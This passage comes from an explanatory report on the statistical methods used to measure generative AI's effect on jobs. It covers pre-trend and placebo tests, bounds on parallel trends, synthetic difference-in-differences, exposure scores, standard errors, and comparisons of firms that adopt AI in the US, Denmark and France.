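| Broad import tariffs, from April 2025 | Factories, warehouses, shops | Hides losses from AI |
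| Fall in share prices, April 2025 | Finance and technology | Overstates losses from AI, briefly |
| $100,000 fee for new H-1B skilled-worker visas, from September 2025 | Programmers and engineers | Overstates losses from AI |

Tariffs and immigration enforcement are the broadest of these shocks, and they mostly affected work with low AI exposure. If they reduced employment there, exposed occupations would look better by comparison. Tariffs also made companies uncertain about their costs, which could have led head offices to postpone hiring. Share prices fell by about a tenth in two days but had recovered by the end of June.

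The federal cuts are the most plausible alternative explanation to AI because they affected educated office workers. But they are unlikely to have caused the decline among young people, since few federal employees are under 30. Dominski, Boes and Lee's estimate also depends heavily on customer service, where most people work for private companies. The visa fee would mainly affect computer occupations, which contribute very little to the estimate.

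Existing controls account for some of these shocks. Tariffs and federal cuts work largely through particular industries, and the estimate remained at −6.57 when Dominski and his co-authors controlled for industry. Immigration enforcement differed from place to place, and the estimate was −8.07 with a separate path for each region. The payroll study's within-firm comparison removes the effect of an employer-wide hiring freeze. None of these controls would remove the effect of a shock that made companies in every industry cut the same kind of office job.

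Crane and Soto point out that every January, officials update the population totals behind the CPS without revising the earlier months. Both January dates that Dominski, Boes and Lee use for new kinds of AI therefore coincide with a break in the survey. If an update adds recent immigrants, the number of workers rises most in construction, cleaning and other less exposed jobs, so exposed occupations seem to fall behind. Crane and Soto's results for coders were similar when they used weights that smooth out these jumps.

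The household survey is missing for October 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not try to reconstruct it later. Crane and Soto fill in October by interpolating between September and November. Dominski, Boes and Lee average November and December instead, so they have a third less data for the last quarter before their agent stage begins.

The missing October 2025 survey also affects comparisons across years. The fourth quarter of 2022 includes October, but the fourth quarter of 2025 covers only November and December, when shops and delivery companies take on holiday staff. Those jobs have low AI exposure, so the gap probably makes exposed occupations look slightly worse at the end of 2025 than they were. Correcting for it would make the estimated decline among young workers smaller in that quarter and its deepening in the next quarter larger, so the missing survey does not explain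 why the decline seemed to deepen in early 2026.

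## Checking the estimates: placebo periods, other exposure scores and statistical precision

Economists cannot test the parallel-trends assumption directly, so they check whether a gap appears in earlier years, when generative AI could not have caused it. They also rerun their regressions with other exposure scores and calculate the smallest effect they could have detected with their data.

### Testing for a divergence before the release

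If more and less exposed occupations were on parallel paths before the release, an event study's coefficients for those earlier periods should all be close to zero. In the usual pre-trend test, economists plot these coefficients with their 95 percent confidence intervals, and the study passes if every interval includes zero.

A study with noisy data can too easily pass a check on the years before the release. Suppose that exposed occupations fall behind by 4 log points every year for reasons unrelated to AI, and that each yearly coefficient has a standard error of 2. If the economist checks one earlier year, the coefficient averages 4, almost exactly the threshold for significance, so the test misses the drift about half the time. In the first year after the release, the drift adds another 4 points, and the economist finds a significant "effect of AI" about half the time, although a test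 at the 5 percent level should make that mistake one time in twenty. By the third year the drift has reached 12 points, and a false finding is almost certain.

Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, ran simulations based on 12 event studies from three leading economics journals. He gave each a steady drift that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the worst case, the resulting error was larger than the effect the study reported, and the 95 percent range contained the true effect only 24 percent of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a drift its data could rule out.

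Roth also found that the error is usually worse among studies that pass the pre-trend test. Every coefficient measures change from the same base period, so if employment in exposed jobs happened to be unusually high then, the earlier decline looks smaller than it was and the later one looks larger. The smaller earlier decline makes a study more likely to pass, so many studies that pass have results exaggerated by chance.

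Even if two groups truly followed parallel trends before a release date, they could still have diverged afterwards for other reasons. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives the example of boys' and girls' average heights, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge, though not because boys have bar mitzvahs at 13. The same survey describes tests that assume the earlier drift was large and require evidence that it was small. In the example above, a coefficient of exactly zero would rule out only drifts of more than 3.3 log points a year.

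### Placebo windows and break dates

A placebo test repeats the comparison, with the same window length and controls, on years before the technology existed. A clear effect in those years counts heavily against a study, while an estimate near zero supports the study only to the extent that the estimate is precise. Dominski, Boes and Lee found a placebo estimate of −0.70 log points for workers under 30, but its 95 percent range runs from about −4.7 to +3.3, so their method could still have produced a spurious decline more than half as large as their headline estimate of −8.20. Their placebo also compares 2021 and 2022 with the years just before the pandemic, and the shocks of that period differed from those of 2023 to 2026.

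An economist can also estimate the dividing line from the data by fitting the regression once for each candidate month, with $Post_t$ switching to 1 in that month, and choosing the month that gives the best fit. Among dozens of candidates, one will fit well by chance, so the test statistic has to exceed a threshold more than twice as high as the one for a date fixed in advance.

A search for a break date always returns one, even if nothing changed suddenly. The yearly gaps in the invented series from the section on release dates were +4, +1, −1, −3, −6 and −10 log points, a gradual decline. The best-fitting single break is at the start of 2024. A slow effect of AI would produce that result, as would a decline that began in 2021 for other reasons. The search is most useful when the break comes too early for AI, as with the June 2022 break in coder employment that Crane and Soto found, or the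 rise in unemployment risk that Frank and colleagues date to early 2022. An early break shows that something else affected exposed jobs, although AI may have added to the effect later.

### Bounding the failure of parallel trends

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a range. They write each event-study coefficient as $\tau_t + \delta_t$, where $\tau_t$ is the true effect and $\delta_t$ is the gap that would have opened anyway. Before the release $\tau_t$ is zero, so the earlier coefficients measure $\delta_t$. They then assume that later steps in $\delta_t$ are at most $\bar M$ times as large as the largest earlier step:

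$$|\delta_{t+1} - \delta_t| \le \bar M \cdot \max_{s<0} |\delta_{s+1} - \delta_s|$$

Setting $\bar M = 1$ assumes that the largest departure from parallel trends between consecutive periods was no bigger after the release than before it.

Henseke and colleagues estimated the UK pay gap between more and less exposed occupations each year relative to 2022, for a difference in exposure of one interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). In log points, the gap was +3.1 in 2017, +3.3 in 2018, +2.3 in 2019, +2.2 in 2020 and −0.1 in 2021. The largest change between consecutive years was the fall of 2.3 from 2020 to 2021. After ChatGPT's release, the gap was +0.3 in 2023, −1.7 in 2024, −3.7 in 2025 and −4.6 in early 2026. Since 2025 is three years after 2022, with $\bar M = 1$ the gap could have moved by up to 3 × 2.3 = 6.9 points by then without AI.

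| Log points | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay gap relative to 2022 | −1.7 | −3.7 | −4.6 |
| Range for the effect, largest earlier step 2.3 | −6.3 to +2.9 | −10.6 to +3.2 | −13.8 to +4.6 |
| Range for the effect, largest earlier step 1.0 | −3.7 to +0.3 | −6.7 to −0.7 | −8.6 to −0.6 |

The first set of ranges includes zero in every year. The 2025 range excludes zero only if $\bar M$ is below 3.7 / 6.9, or 0.54. This threshold, which economists call the breakdown value, is low. The last row leaves out the pandemic step of 2020–21, which makes the 1.0 between 2018 and 2019 the largest earlier step. The ranges for 2025 and 2026 then exclude zero. Whether AI could have narrowed the pay gap therefore depends on whether the years after 2022 were as disturbed as 2021 or as calm as 2019, which is a judgment about economic history, not statistics. The full method also allows for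 sampling error, which would widen all these ranges.

Rambachan and Roth's second restriction limits how much the *slope* of the gap can change from one period to the next. It suits a long, smooth decline, such as the fall in young graduates' job-finding rate since about 2000. It would be of little use for the UK pay series, whose slope changed by 2.4 points from one year to the next around 2021.

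If employers anticipated AI, the earlier steps also contain their early response, so the right side of the inequality is unknown, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* points out. A bound can also mislead when the earlier years happen to be calm. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) gives a case in which a spurious effect passes this kind of analysis.

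*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* describes another kind of bound, which suits a confounder such as the business cycle. It uses two comparison groups, one more cyclical than the exposed group and one less, and assumes that without AI, employment in the exposed group would have changed by an amount between the changes in the other two. Suppose that employment fell by 4 log points in the more cyclical group, rose by 1 in the less cyclical group and fell by 6 in exposed occupations. The effect of AI is then between −2 and −7 log points. It is hard to be sure that one group is more cyclical than the exposed group and the other less, since economists disagree about whether exposed jobs were more or less sensitive to the 2022 rate rises than construction was.

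### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Some economists try to repair a pre-trend before estimating anything. Synthetic difference-in-differences gives each less exposed occupation $j$ a weight $\omega_j$ and each month before the release a weight $\lambda_t$. The weights cannot be negative, and each set adds up to 1. The occupation weights make the weighted average of less exposed occupations follow the exposed group's path before the release as closely as possible:

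$$\hat\omega = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{t \le T_0} \Big(\bar Y_{exposed,\,t} - \sum_j \omega_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2$$

Here $T_0$ is the last month before the release. The month weights favor the earlier months that best predict how the less exposed occupations fared later. The estimate is then an ordinary difference-in-differences on the weighted data.

The method can remove a confounder that also operated in the past. Suppose a slump raises unemployment by 2 points in exposed occupations, 4 in roofing and 0.8 in nursing. A plain average of roofers and nurses rises by 2.4 points, which makes exposed jobs look resilient. With weights of 3/8 on roofers and 5/8 on nurses, the average rises by 2 points and the bias disappears. Researchers don't need to identify the confounder, as long as it varied enough before the release to show which occupations were sensitive to it.

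Chen and colleagues applied the method to monthly CPS data from January 2010 to August 2025. They defined an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that appear in conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They estimated the effect separately for each exposed occupation and then averaged the estimates.

| Effect on exposed occupations | Plain difference-in-differences | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
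| Unemployment rate, percentage points | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Weekly earnings, January 2010 dollars | +96 | +89 |

The earnings gain is almost unchanged after the reweighting, unlike the rise in unemployment. The $89 gain is roughly $130 a week at 2025 prices. Most exposed occupations had higher earnings than the method predicted, though some had lower. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models made exposed workers more productive, and that employers at first responded by raising pay rather than changing how many people they employed.

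An occupation's average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. Take an occupation with 20 beginners earning $800 a week and 80 experienced workers earning $1,500, for an average of $1,360. If employers let the number of beginners fall to 10, the average rises to $1,422. Payroll records show that young workers became scarcer in exposed occupations over these years, so part of the $89 may reflect the decline in hiring that does not show up in the unemployment figures. The 2024 change in how the CPS records high earnings also came after the release, so weighting earlier months cannot correct for it.

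The same limit applies to any shock without a precedent in the earlier data. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) explains that the method assumes the weights match the groups' underlying sensitivities, not just their past outcomes. Interest rates stayed low from 2010 to the middle of 2022, so data from those years contain little information about which occupations suffer when the policy rate passes 5 percent. Occupations that matched well until 2022 could therefore respond differently afterward. The original proof in *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) requires many comparison units and many earlier periods. Chen and colleagues had about 155 months of data, but the only severe downturn in them was the pandemic, which was unusual.

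### Changing the exposure score

None of the checks so far varies the exposure score. In *Who Uses AI?*, by Michelle Yin and Burhan Ogut, the estimates depend on which platform supplies the usage data for the score. Across ten such scores, each used in the same regression on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024, the largest employment estimate is 1.9 times the smallest, and the largest wage estimate is 3.7 times the smallest. Six of the ten scores fail the pre-trend test.

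To correct for each platform's mix of users, Yin and Ogut divide an occupation's share of conversations by its share of US employment. On Claude's consumer product the ratio is about 9 for computer and mathematical occupations and about 0.08 for food preparation. Dividing the exposure score by this ratio removes the overrepresentation. The results change a great deal:

| Change in employment per standard deviation of exposure, percentage points | Original score | Reweighted to the workforce |
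|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's composite score | −0.139 | −0.010 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 |

They treat the two figures in each row as the ends of a range for the true effect, so the platform's mix of users could account for almost all of the estimate for Anthropic's score. The range is valid only if the platform also overrepresents certain tasks *within* each occupation in the same direction, which nobody can check with current data.

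The reweighted score is also odd, because it gives large occupations high scores for having many workers per conversation. It ranks customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers highest, while the original score's top occupations were statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries. Cashiers seem unlikely to be among the occupations most exposed to AI, so the near-zero estimate may partly reflect a poor score. The safer conclusion is that an estimate based on one platform's data needs repeating with another's.

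Exposure scores generated by language models raise a similar problem. Henseke and colleagues had nine models from three companies rate the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The models' rankings of jobs by exposure were broadly similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Henseke and colleagues therefore used ranks and ran every regression once for each model.

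In official counts of online job advertisements, a gap of one interquartile range in exposure was associated with 17.5 log points (about 16 percent) fewer advertisements from early 2023 to mid-2025. All nine models gave a clearly negative estimate. But more and less exposed occupations were not moving in parallel before ChatGPT's release. For new advertisements, the more exposed occupations were 24 to 31 log points higher relative to the less exposed ones in 2017–2019 than just before the release, and they had lost that extra lead by the third quarter of 2020. The relative fall after the release averages 14.7 points, so most of the decline came before the release.

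Giving remote work its own path over time changes the pooled estimate for new advertisements from −13.7 log points to +9.4, with a standard error of 6.9. Seven of the nine models then give a significant increase in advertisements for exposed jobs, and the other two give small decreases. Disagreement between the models accounts for 98 percent of the uncertainty, so an economist who used a single model would report a standard error about a seventh as large. The choice among the same nine scores hardly matters for pay, where every estimate since 2022 lies between −1.8 and −2.3 log points. The choice of model matters most when the controls leave little independent variation in exposure, as they do once remote work is in the regression.

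### One event and about 22 groups

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and its size depends on what the economist counts as an independent observation. Economists usually count each of several hundred occupations as one. But a shock to office work affects bookkeepers, payroll clerks and receptionists together, and all three have high exposure scores, so they provide less information than three unrelated occupations would.

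A standard approximation shows how much this can matter. If each group contains $m$ occupations, the reported standard error should grow by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_e}$$

where $\rho_x$ is how strongly exposure is correlated within a group and $\rho_e$ is how strongly the shocks are. Dominski, Boes and Lee have more than 400 occupations in 22 major groups, so $m$ is about 20. Three quarters of the variation in their exposure measure lies between the groups, so $\rho_x$ is about 0.75. They treat occupations as independent, and their headline estimate for workers under 30 is −8.20 with a standard error of 1.92.

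| Correlation of shocks within a group | Standard error | Size an estimate needs to be significant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

The headline estimate remains statistically significant under a modest correlation but not under a stronger one. (The last column uses a threshold of 2.08 standard errors instead of 1.96 because there are only 22 groups.) The separate estimate that compares occupations only within major groups is safer because it removes any shock that hits a whole group. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, computes its standard errors by major group and acknowledges that the result is approximate with so few groups.

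Standard errors can also be far too small when a study treats related observations as independent. Henseke and colleagues count the same occupation in two local districts as two independent cases, although its exposure score is identical in both. Yin and Ogut group workers by state when calculating standard errors, but a slump among programmers can affect California and Texas in the same month.

Econometricians have methods for comparisons with few groups, but these are poorly suited to studying AI. One method estimates the usual size of group-wide shocks from the many groups that the event did not affect, but AI has touched every large group of occupations. A popular alternative, the cluster wild bootstrap, did well in early simulations with as few as five groups. However, *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* describes later work showing that it needs the groups to respond in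 similar ways, which is doubtful for programmers and nurses.

ChatGPT also reached every occupation and state on the same day, so the 43 months of data after November 2022 are repeated observations of one event. A rough check compares the latest change with changes over the four separate three-year windows from 2010 to 2022. If AI had no effect and all five windows were alike, the latest would still have the largest change one time in five. Different release dates across occupations would help, but economists would have to infer them from judgments about what each model could do.

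### What a null result can rule out

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, published by Anthropic in March, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) state what their data could detect, which few papers in this field do. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure, a score that counts tasks people already use Claude for at work, with the 30 percent of workers who have none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and it did not rise when they moved the cutoff for "exposed" anywhere from the median to the 95th percentile. They found no clear effect among workers aged 22 to 25 or in records of unemployment benefits.

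They estimate that they could have detected a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point. The most exposed group is a quarter of the US labor force, or more than 40 million people, so AI could have put up to about 400,000 of them out of work without a detectable effect in the study. If the 1-point figure is the half-width of their 95 percent confidence interval, a true 1-point rise would be statistically significant only about half the time, and reliable detection would require a rise of roughly 1.4 points. The result does rule out a severe downturn in exposed jobs. Unemployment in the most exposed group was about 3 percent, and a doubling like the national one in 2007–2009 would have been detectable.

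To include first-time applicants, Massenkoff and McCrory also counted how many 22- to 25-year-olds started a new job each month. Entry into exposed occupations was 14 percent lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, which is barely statistically significant. They found no such fall for workers over 25. The 14 percent is an average over the whole period after the release, but the series for exposed and unexposed occupations separate only in 2024. If there was no fall in 2023 and the gap then held steady for two years, the fall in those two years would be about 21 percent.

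The estimate is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, because the researchers tried several. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* corrects for this with the Holm method, which for its 16 main tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 / 16, or about 0.003. A result just under 0.05 would fail this correction even with only two tests. The base year also matters, because advertisements for exposed jobs peaked in the spring of 2022. Some of the young people whom employers did not hire may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or gone back to school. People surveyed in consecutive months also sometimes report a change of job that did not happen.

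## Comparing firms and workers that use AI with those that do not

ChatGPT's release gives economists only one event to study, however many months of data follow it, while employers' decisions to use AI give them thousands of events on different dates. If one insurer bought chatbots for its staff in 2023, another waited until 2025 and a third still has none, an economist can compare the three over time. Economists can also make the comparison within a single occupation. If higher interest rates cut the hiring of accountants everywhere, accountants at firms with and without AI should be affected equally, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect of interest rates.

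### When adoption dates differ

Economists call this staggered adoption. The obvious regression keeps an effect for each firm and each period, and replaces the single release date with an indicator $D_{ft}$ that switches to 1 when firm $f$ adopts AI:

$$\ln E_{ft} = \alpha_f + \delta_t + \theta D_{ft} + \varepsilon_{ft}$$

This two-way fixed effects regression can give a misleading estimate if the effect of AI grows over time. In the invented example below, AI is the only thing that changes employment, and the two groups of firms are equally large.

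| Employment, log points relative to 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt in 2024 | 0 | −2 | −8 |
| Firms that adopt in 2025 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

AI reduces employment at every adopter, by an average of 4 log points over the three group-years with AI. The regression nevertheless gives +1, the average of two comparisons. From 2023 to 2024, employment fell by 2 log points at the early adopters and did not change at the others, a difference of −2. From 2024 to 2025, it fell by 2 at the late adopters and by 6 at the early ones, a difference of +4. The second difference is positive because the regression uses the early adopters as the comparison group while AI is still reducing their employment.

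The remedy is to compare each group of adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted, estimate a separate effect for each year, and average the estimates. With a third group that never adopts and whose employment stays flat, the estimates are −2, −8 and −2, which give the correct average of −4.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is becoming harder because fewer firms do not use it. Genre and Parpais report that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. The remaining third may be unusual in other ways, such as having little office work.

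### Danish workers and workplaces

The most detailed study of adopters comes from Denmark, where the statistics office can survey residents through their official digital mailboxes and match the answers to monthly records of their earnings, hours and occupation. In late 2023 the office invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, software developers, customer support staff and teachers, to take a survey, and it did the same a year later. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the second survey.

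Using records up to June 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out average effects on earnings and hours larger than 1 percent. In a revised version with records up to December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Their monthly regression for worker $i$ is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t' X_i + \sum_{k \neq b} \beta_k\,(A_i \times \mathbf{1}[t = k]) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

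Here $A_i$ is 1 for workers who use chatbots, $b$ is November 2022, and $X_i$ contains occupation, age, gender and experience. The coefficients $\lambda_t$ vary by month, so the regression compares chatbot users only with non-users in the same occupation in the same month. The survey does not record when people started using chatbots, and most people increase their use gradually. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore use ChatGPT's release as the start date for everyone, which avoids the faulty comparison between early and late adopters.

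Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than non-users at workplaces that did not encourage them, and users without that encouragement earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release and did not change afterward. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7 percent said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

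The method did detect one change. By December 2024, chatbot users were working more hours in their newest occupation than non-users, by about 4 percent of a full-time job, because more of them had switched occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points more than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them switch, or people new to an occupation may find chatbots more useful.

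Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encourage chatbot use, about 43 percent of the total, with those that do not. Early-career employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their estimates rule out a drop of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers at these workplaces. If all of them had seen a drop that large, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. It actually fell by about 0.6 points, so adoption by employers could explain at most a quarter of the decline.

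These intervals allow larger effects than they appear to. Early-career workers make up only about 8 percent of employment in these occupations, so a third of a percentage point is about 4 percent of their jobs, not far below the 5.5 percent relative decline that Lodefalk and colleagues found in Sweden by mid-2025. Workers in the comparison workplaces also used AI. About 40 percent of them had used a chatbot at work, and the share was almost twice as high where employers had taken some initiative. If the effect of AI is proportional to the share of workers who use it, this comparison captures only about 40 percent of the effect of going from no users to all users. A limit of 2 percent on the difference in hours would then allow a full effect of about 5 percent.

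The records also end in December 2024, before reasoning models and agents came into wide use, so they do not cover the period when the US payroll gap grew from 15 to 19 percent.

### Junior jobs at American firms

American economists have no comparable link between surveys and registers, so they infer adoption from other data. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used résumés and job advertisements covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms between 2015 and 2025. They searched the text of the advertisements and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for an "AI integrator", a job dedicated to putting generative AI to use in the firm. From the first quarter of 2023, junior employment fell sharply at adopting firms relative to others, while senior employment kept rising. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left.

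They also used a triple difference, which subtracts the change among seniors as well. The figures in this example are invented.

| Change in employment, log points | Junior | Senior | Junior minus senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopt AI | −7 | +3 | −10 |
| Other firms | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| Difference | −6 | +1 | −7 |

The −7 excludes anything that affected juniors and seniors at a firm equally, such as a lost contract, and anything that affected juniors equally at all firms. It still includes shocks that hit juniors hardest at the kind of firm that adopts AI. Firms that advertise for AI integrators probably employ many programmers, and many such firms hired heavily in 2021. They might have cut junior hiring two years later even without AI.

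The timing gives some support to that suspicion, since few firms could have built generative AI into their work by early 2023.

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, measured adoption by what 21,559 US firms spent on AI through Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment and employs two of the three economists. At the firms that spent the most, total employment rose by about 10 percent after adoption and entry-level employment by 12 percent. Firms that spent little saw no significant change. But a firm that is hiring also needs more AI subscriptions for its new staff, so growth may have caused some of the spending.

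The disagreement between the two studies shows how much the results depend on the definition of an adopter. A firm that gives every worker a chatbot but never posts a job for an AI integrator counts as a non-adopter in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data but could count as a heavy adopter in Ramp's.

### Fewer hires and the same headcount in France

In October 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, published *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. It found that since late 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in the occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring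 in office jobs. But the study found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms.

The two findings concern different outcomes. Total employment depends on departures as well as hires, and Bergeaud and colleagues found that contract terminations were also declining. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 150 people a year and loses 150. If both numbers fall to 120, the firm stays the same size but hires 30 fewer people, many of whom would have been young.

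AI could cause this pattern, but so could a weak economy in which people hold on to their jobs. According to Journal du Net, French jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, so remote work complicates the French comparison of occupations as it does the American ones.

### Why adoption does not remove the business cycle

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons of AI adopters with non-adopters promising, but list four difficulties that Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink discuss in a 2026 working paper. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, economists measure adoption poorly, employers may act before they adopt, and AI at one firm may affect others.

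Because firms choose, the comparison gives

$$\hat\theta = \tau_A + (g_A - g_N)$$

where $\tau_A$ is the true effect on adopters, $g_A$ is how much adopters would have grown without AI, and $g_N$ is how much the other firms grew. If adopters would have grown by 4 log points more than other firms and AI costs them 4, the estimate is zero. If struggling firms adopt AI to cut costs, the error has the opposite sign.

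The business cycle can affect both whether a firm adopts AI and how many people it hires. When credit is expensive, a firm with plenty of cash may keep hiring and buy AI software, while an indebted competitor does neither. An economist comparing the two would then wrongly conclude that AI had raised employment, when the difference came from the firms' finances.

Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms. Using Danish surveys, Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Adopts AI* that larger firms and those with better digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI, and that firms with more university graduates from outside science and engineering were more likely to adopt generative AI. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) identified adopters from what companies told investors on earnings calls and found that they already differed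 from other firms before adopting. In a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analyzed in May, heavier AI users in manufacturing and services expected faster employment growth. AI may have helped those firms, or firms with good prospects may have used more of it.

To address the problem, Humlum and Vestergaard check that users and non-users were on similar paths before ChatGPT. They also repeat the earnings analysis using only the differences in use that come from employers' policies. Workers do not choose these policies, so this removes much of the bias from workers choosing whether to use AI, but employers still set the policies for business reasons.

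Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, try to remove the firm's own choice to adopt AI from the comparison. Using data on more than 12,000 firms, they assign each EU firm the adoption rate of comparable US firms, which the EU firm's own orders cannot influence. They estimate that AI raised labor productivity by 4 percent and did not reduce firms' employment. This method works only if the conditions that led US firms to adopt AI did not affect hiring at the comparable EU firms in other ways. A worldwide slump in software would violate that assumption.

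Misclassifying which firms use AI usually pulls the estimated effect toward zero. Suppose adopters lose 10 log points of junior employment, other firms lose none, and a fifth of the firms in each group belong in the other. The measured losses are then 8 and 2, and the estimated effect is −6 instead of −10. Such errors are likely, since *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) shows that surveys measure adoption differently depending on how they word the question.

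A yes-or-no measure also treats very different uses of AI as the same. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Etheridge and Morais, surveyed nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms. About one in five firms with AI systems tailored to their operations had cut staff because of AI, compared with 3 percent of firms that used only general tools such as ChatGPT. Just over half of the firms used AI and about a tenth had tailored systems, so only about 6 percent of all users had made such cuts. Comparing users with non-users would mostly measure the effect of the general tools.

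Some of AI's effects on employment occur outside the firms that adopt it. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), which follows the spending of thousands of companies from 2021 to 2025, finds that firms used AI to replace freelancers they had hired through online marketplaces. Those freelancers were never on the firms' payrolls, so a study of the firms' employees would miss their lost work.

Adopters may also take customers or workers from competitors. If an adopter grows by 5 log points and an equally large rival shrinks by 5 as a result, the estimate is +10, although total employment has not changed. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small in Denmark because adopters' own employment and earnings did not change, leaving little change that could affect other firms. They also note that the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable share of about 20 percent of the country's hours and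 earnings. Their argument is weaker for employers who stop hiring because of what they *expect* AI to do, since those employers can react without any change at an adopting firm.

### What comparisons within a firm can solve

The payroll study's firm-time effects avoid some of these problems because they compare more exposed jobs with less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month.

| Problem | Comparing adopters with other firms | Comparing jobs within each firm |
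|---|---|---|
| Growing or struggling firms adopt first | Error in either direction | No error if the firm's fortunes change all its jobs in the same proportion |
| Poor data on adoption | Usually pulls the estimate toward zero | Needs no adoption data, but relies on exposure scores |
| Employers cut hiring before they use AI | Hidden if non-adopters do it too | Part of the estimate, unless it began in the base period |
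| AI changes employment at firms without it | Distorts the comparison group | Left out if it changes the whole firm equally |

Firm-time effects still leave in the estimate any shock that makes a firm cut its exposed jobs in particular.

Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, in *Across the Atlantic*, applied this kind of within-firm comparison to large US and EU firms up to October 2025. Early-career employment fell after 2022 in both regions, and fell further in the more exposed groups. With firm-wide shocks removed, the declines were similar in size. That similarity counts against purely American explanations such as the Section 174 tax change, but not against remote work or interest rates, since remote work spread in both regions and both central banks raised rates in 2022.

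### How both results can be true

A decline in exposed jobs is consistent with a null result among adopters. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for a country where both comparisons are free of measurement error.

| Change in the number of young workers, log points | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that use AI | −10 | 0 |
| Employers that do not | −10 | 0 |

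Comparing jobs by exposure gives −10, while comparing employers by adoption gives 0. Higher interest rates or the end of the hiring boom could produce both numbers by hurting exposed jobs at both kinds of employer, in which case AI would have had no effect. Alternatively, managers at both might have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon. AI would then have caused the whole decline, even though using it made no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard mention both macroeconomic changes and hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as possible causes of the Danish decline.

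Another possibility is that AI has offsetting effects inside the adopting firms. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, split the change in a firm's demand for labor after it adopts AI into a productivity effect on the whole firm and a change in the tasks that each type of worker does. Suppose productivity gains let an adopter expand all its jobs by 6 log points, but AI takes over some tasks and so reduces its need for exposed beginners by 6. The firm then employs as many exposed beginners as before and 6 log points more of everyone else. A comparison with a firm that doesn't use AI and whose employment is unchanged would show no effect on exposed beginners, while a comparison within the adopting firm would show them falling behind by 6 log points. Ramp's finding that heavy spenders hired more could therefore be true even if exposed jobs declined relative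 to other jobs within those firms.

Large effects at a few firms can also produce an average effect too small to detect. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarizes a survey in which about 90 percent of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the past three years. If the other tenth had each cut employment by 10 percent, the average effect would be 1 percent, which the Danish study could not distinguish from zero.

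The different periods covered by the data also explain part of the contrast. The decline in the US payroll data, estimated with firm-time effects, was not yet statistically significant when the Danish records ended, so the two sets of results conflict little over the years they share.

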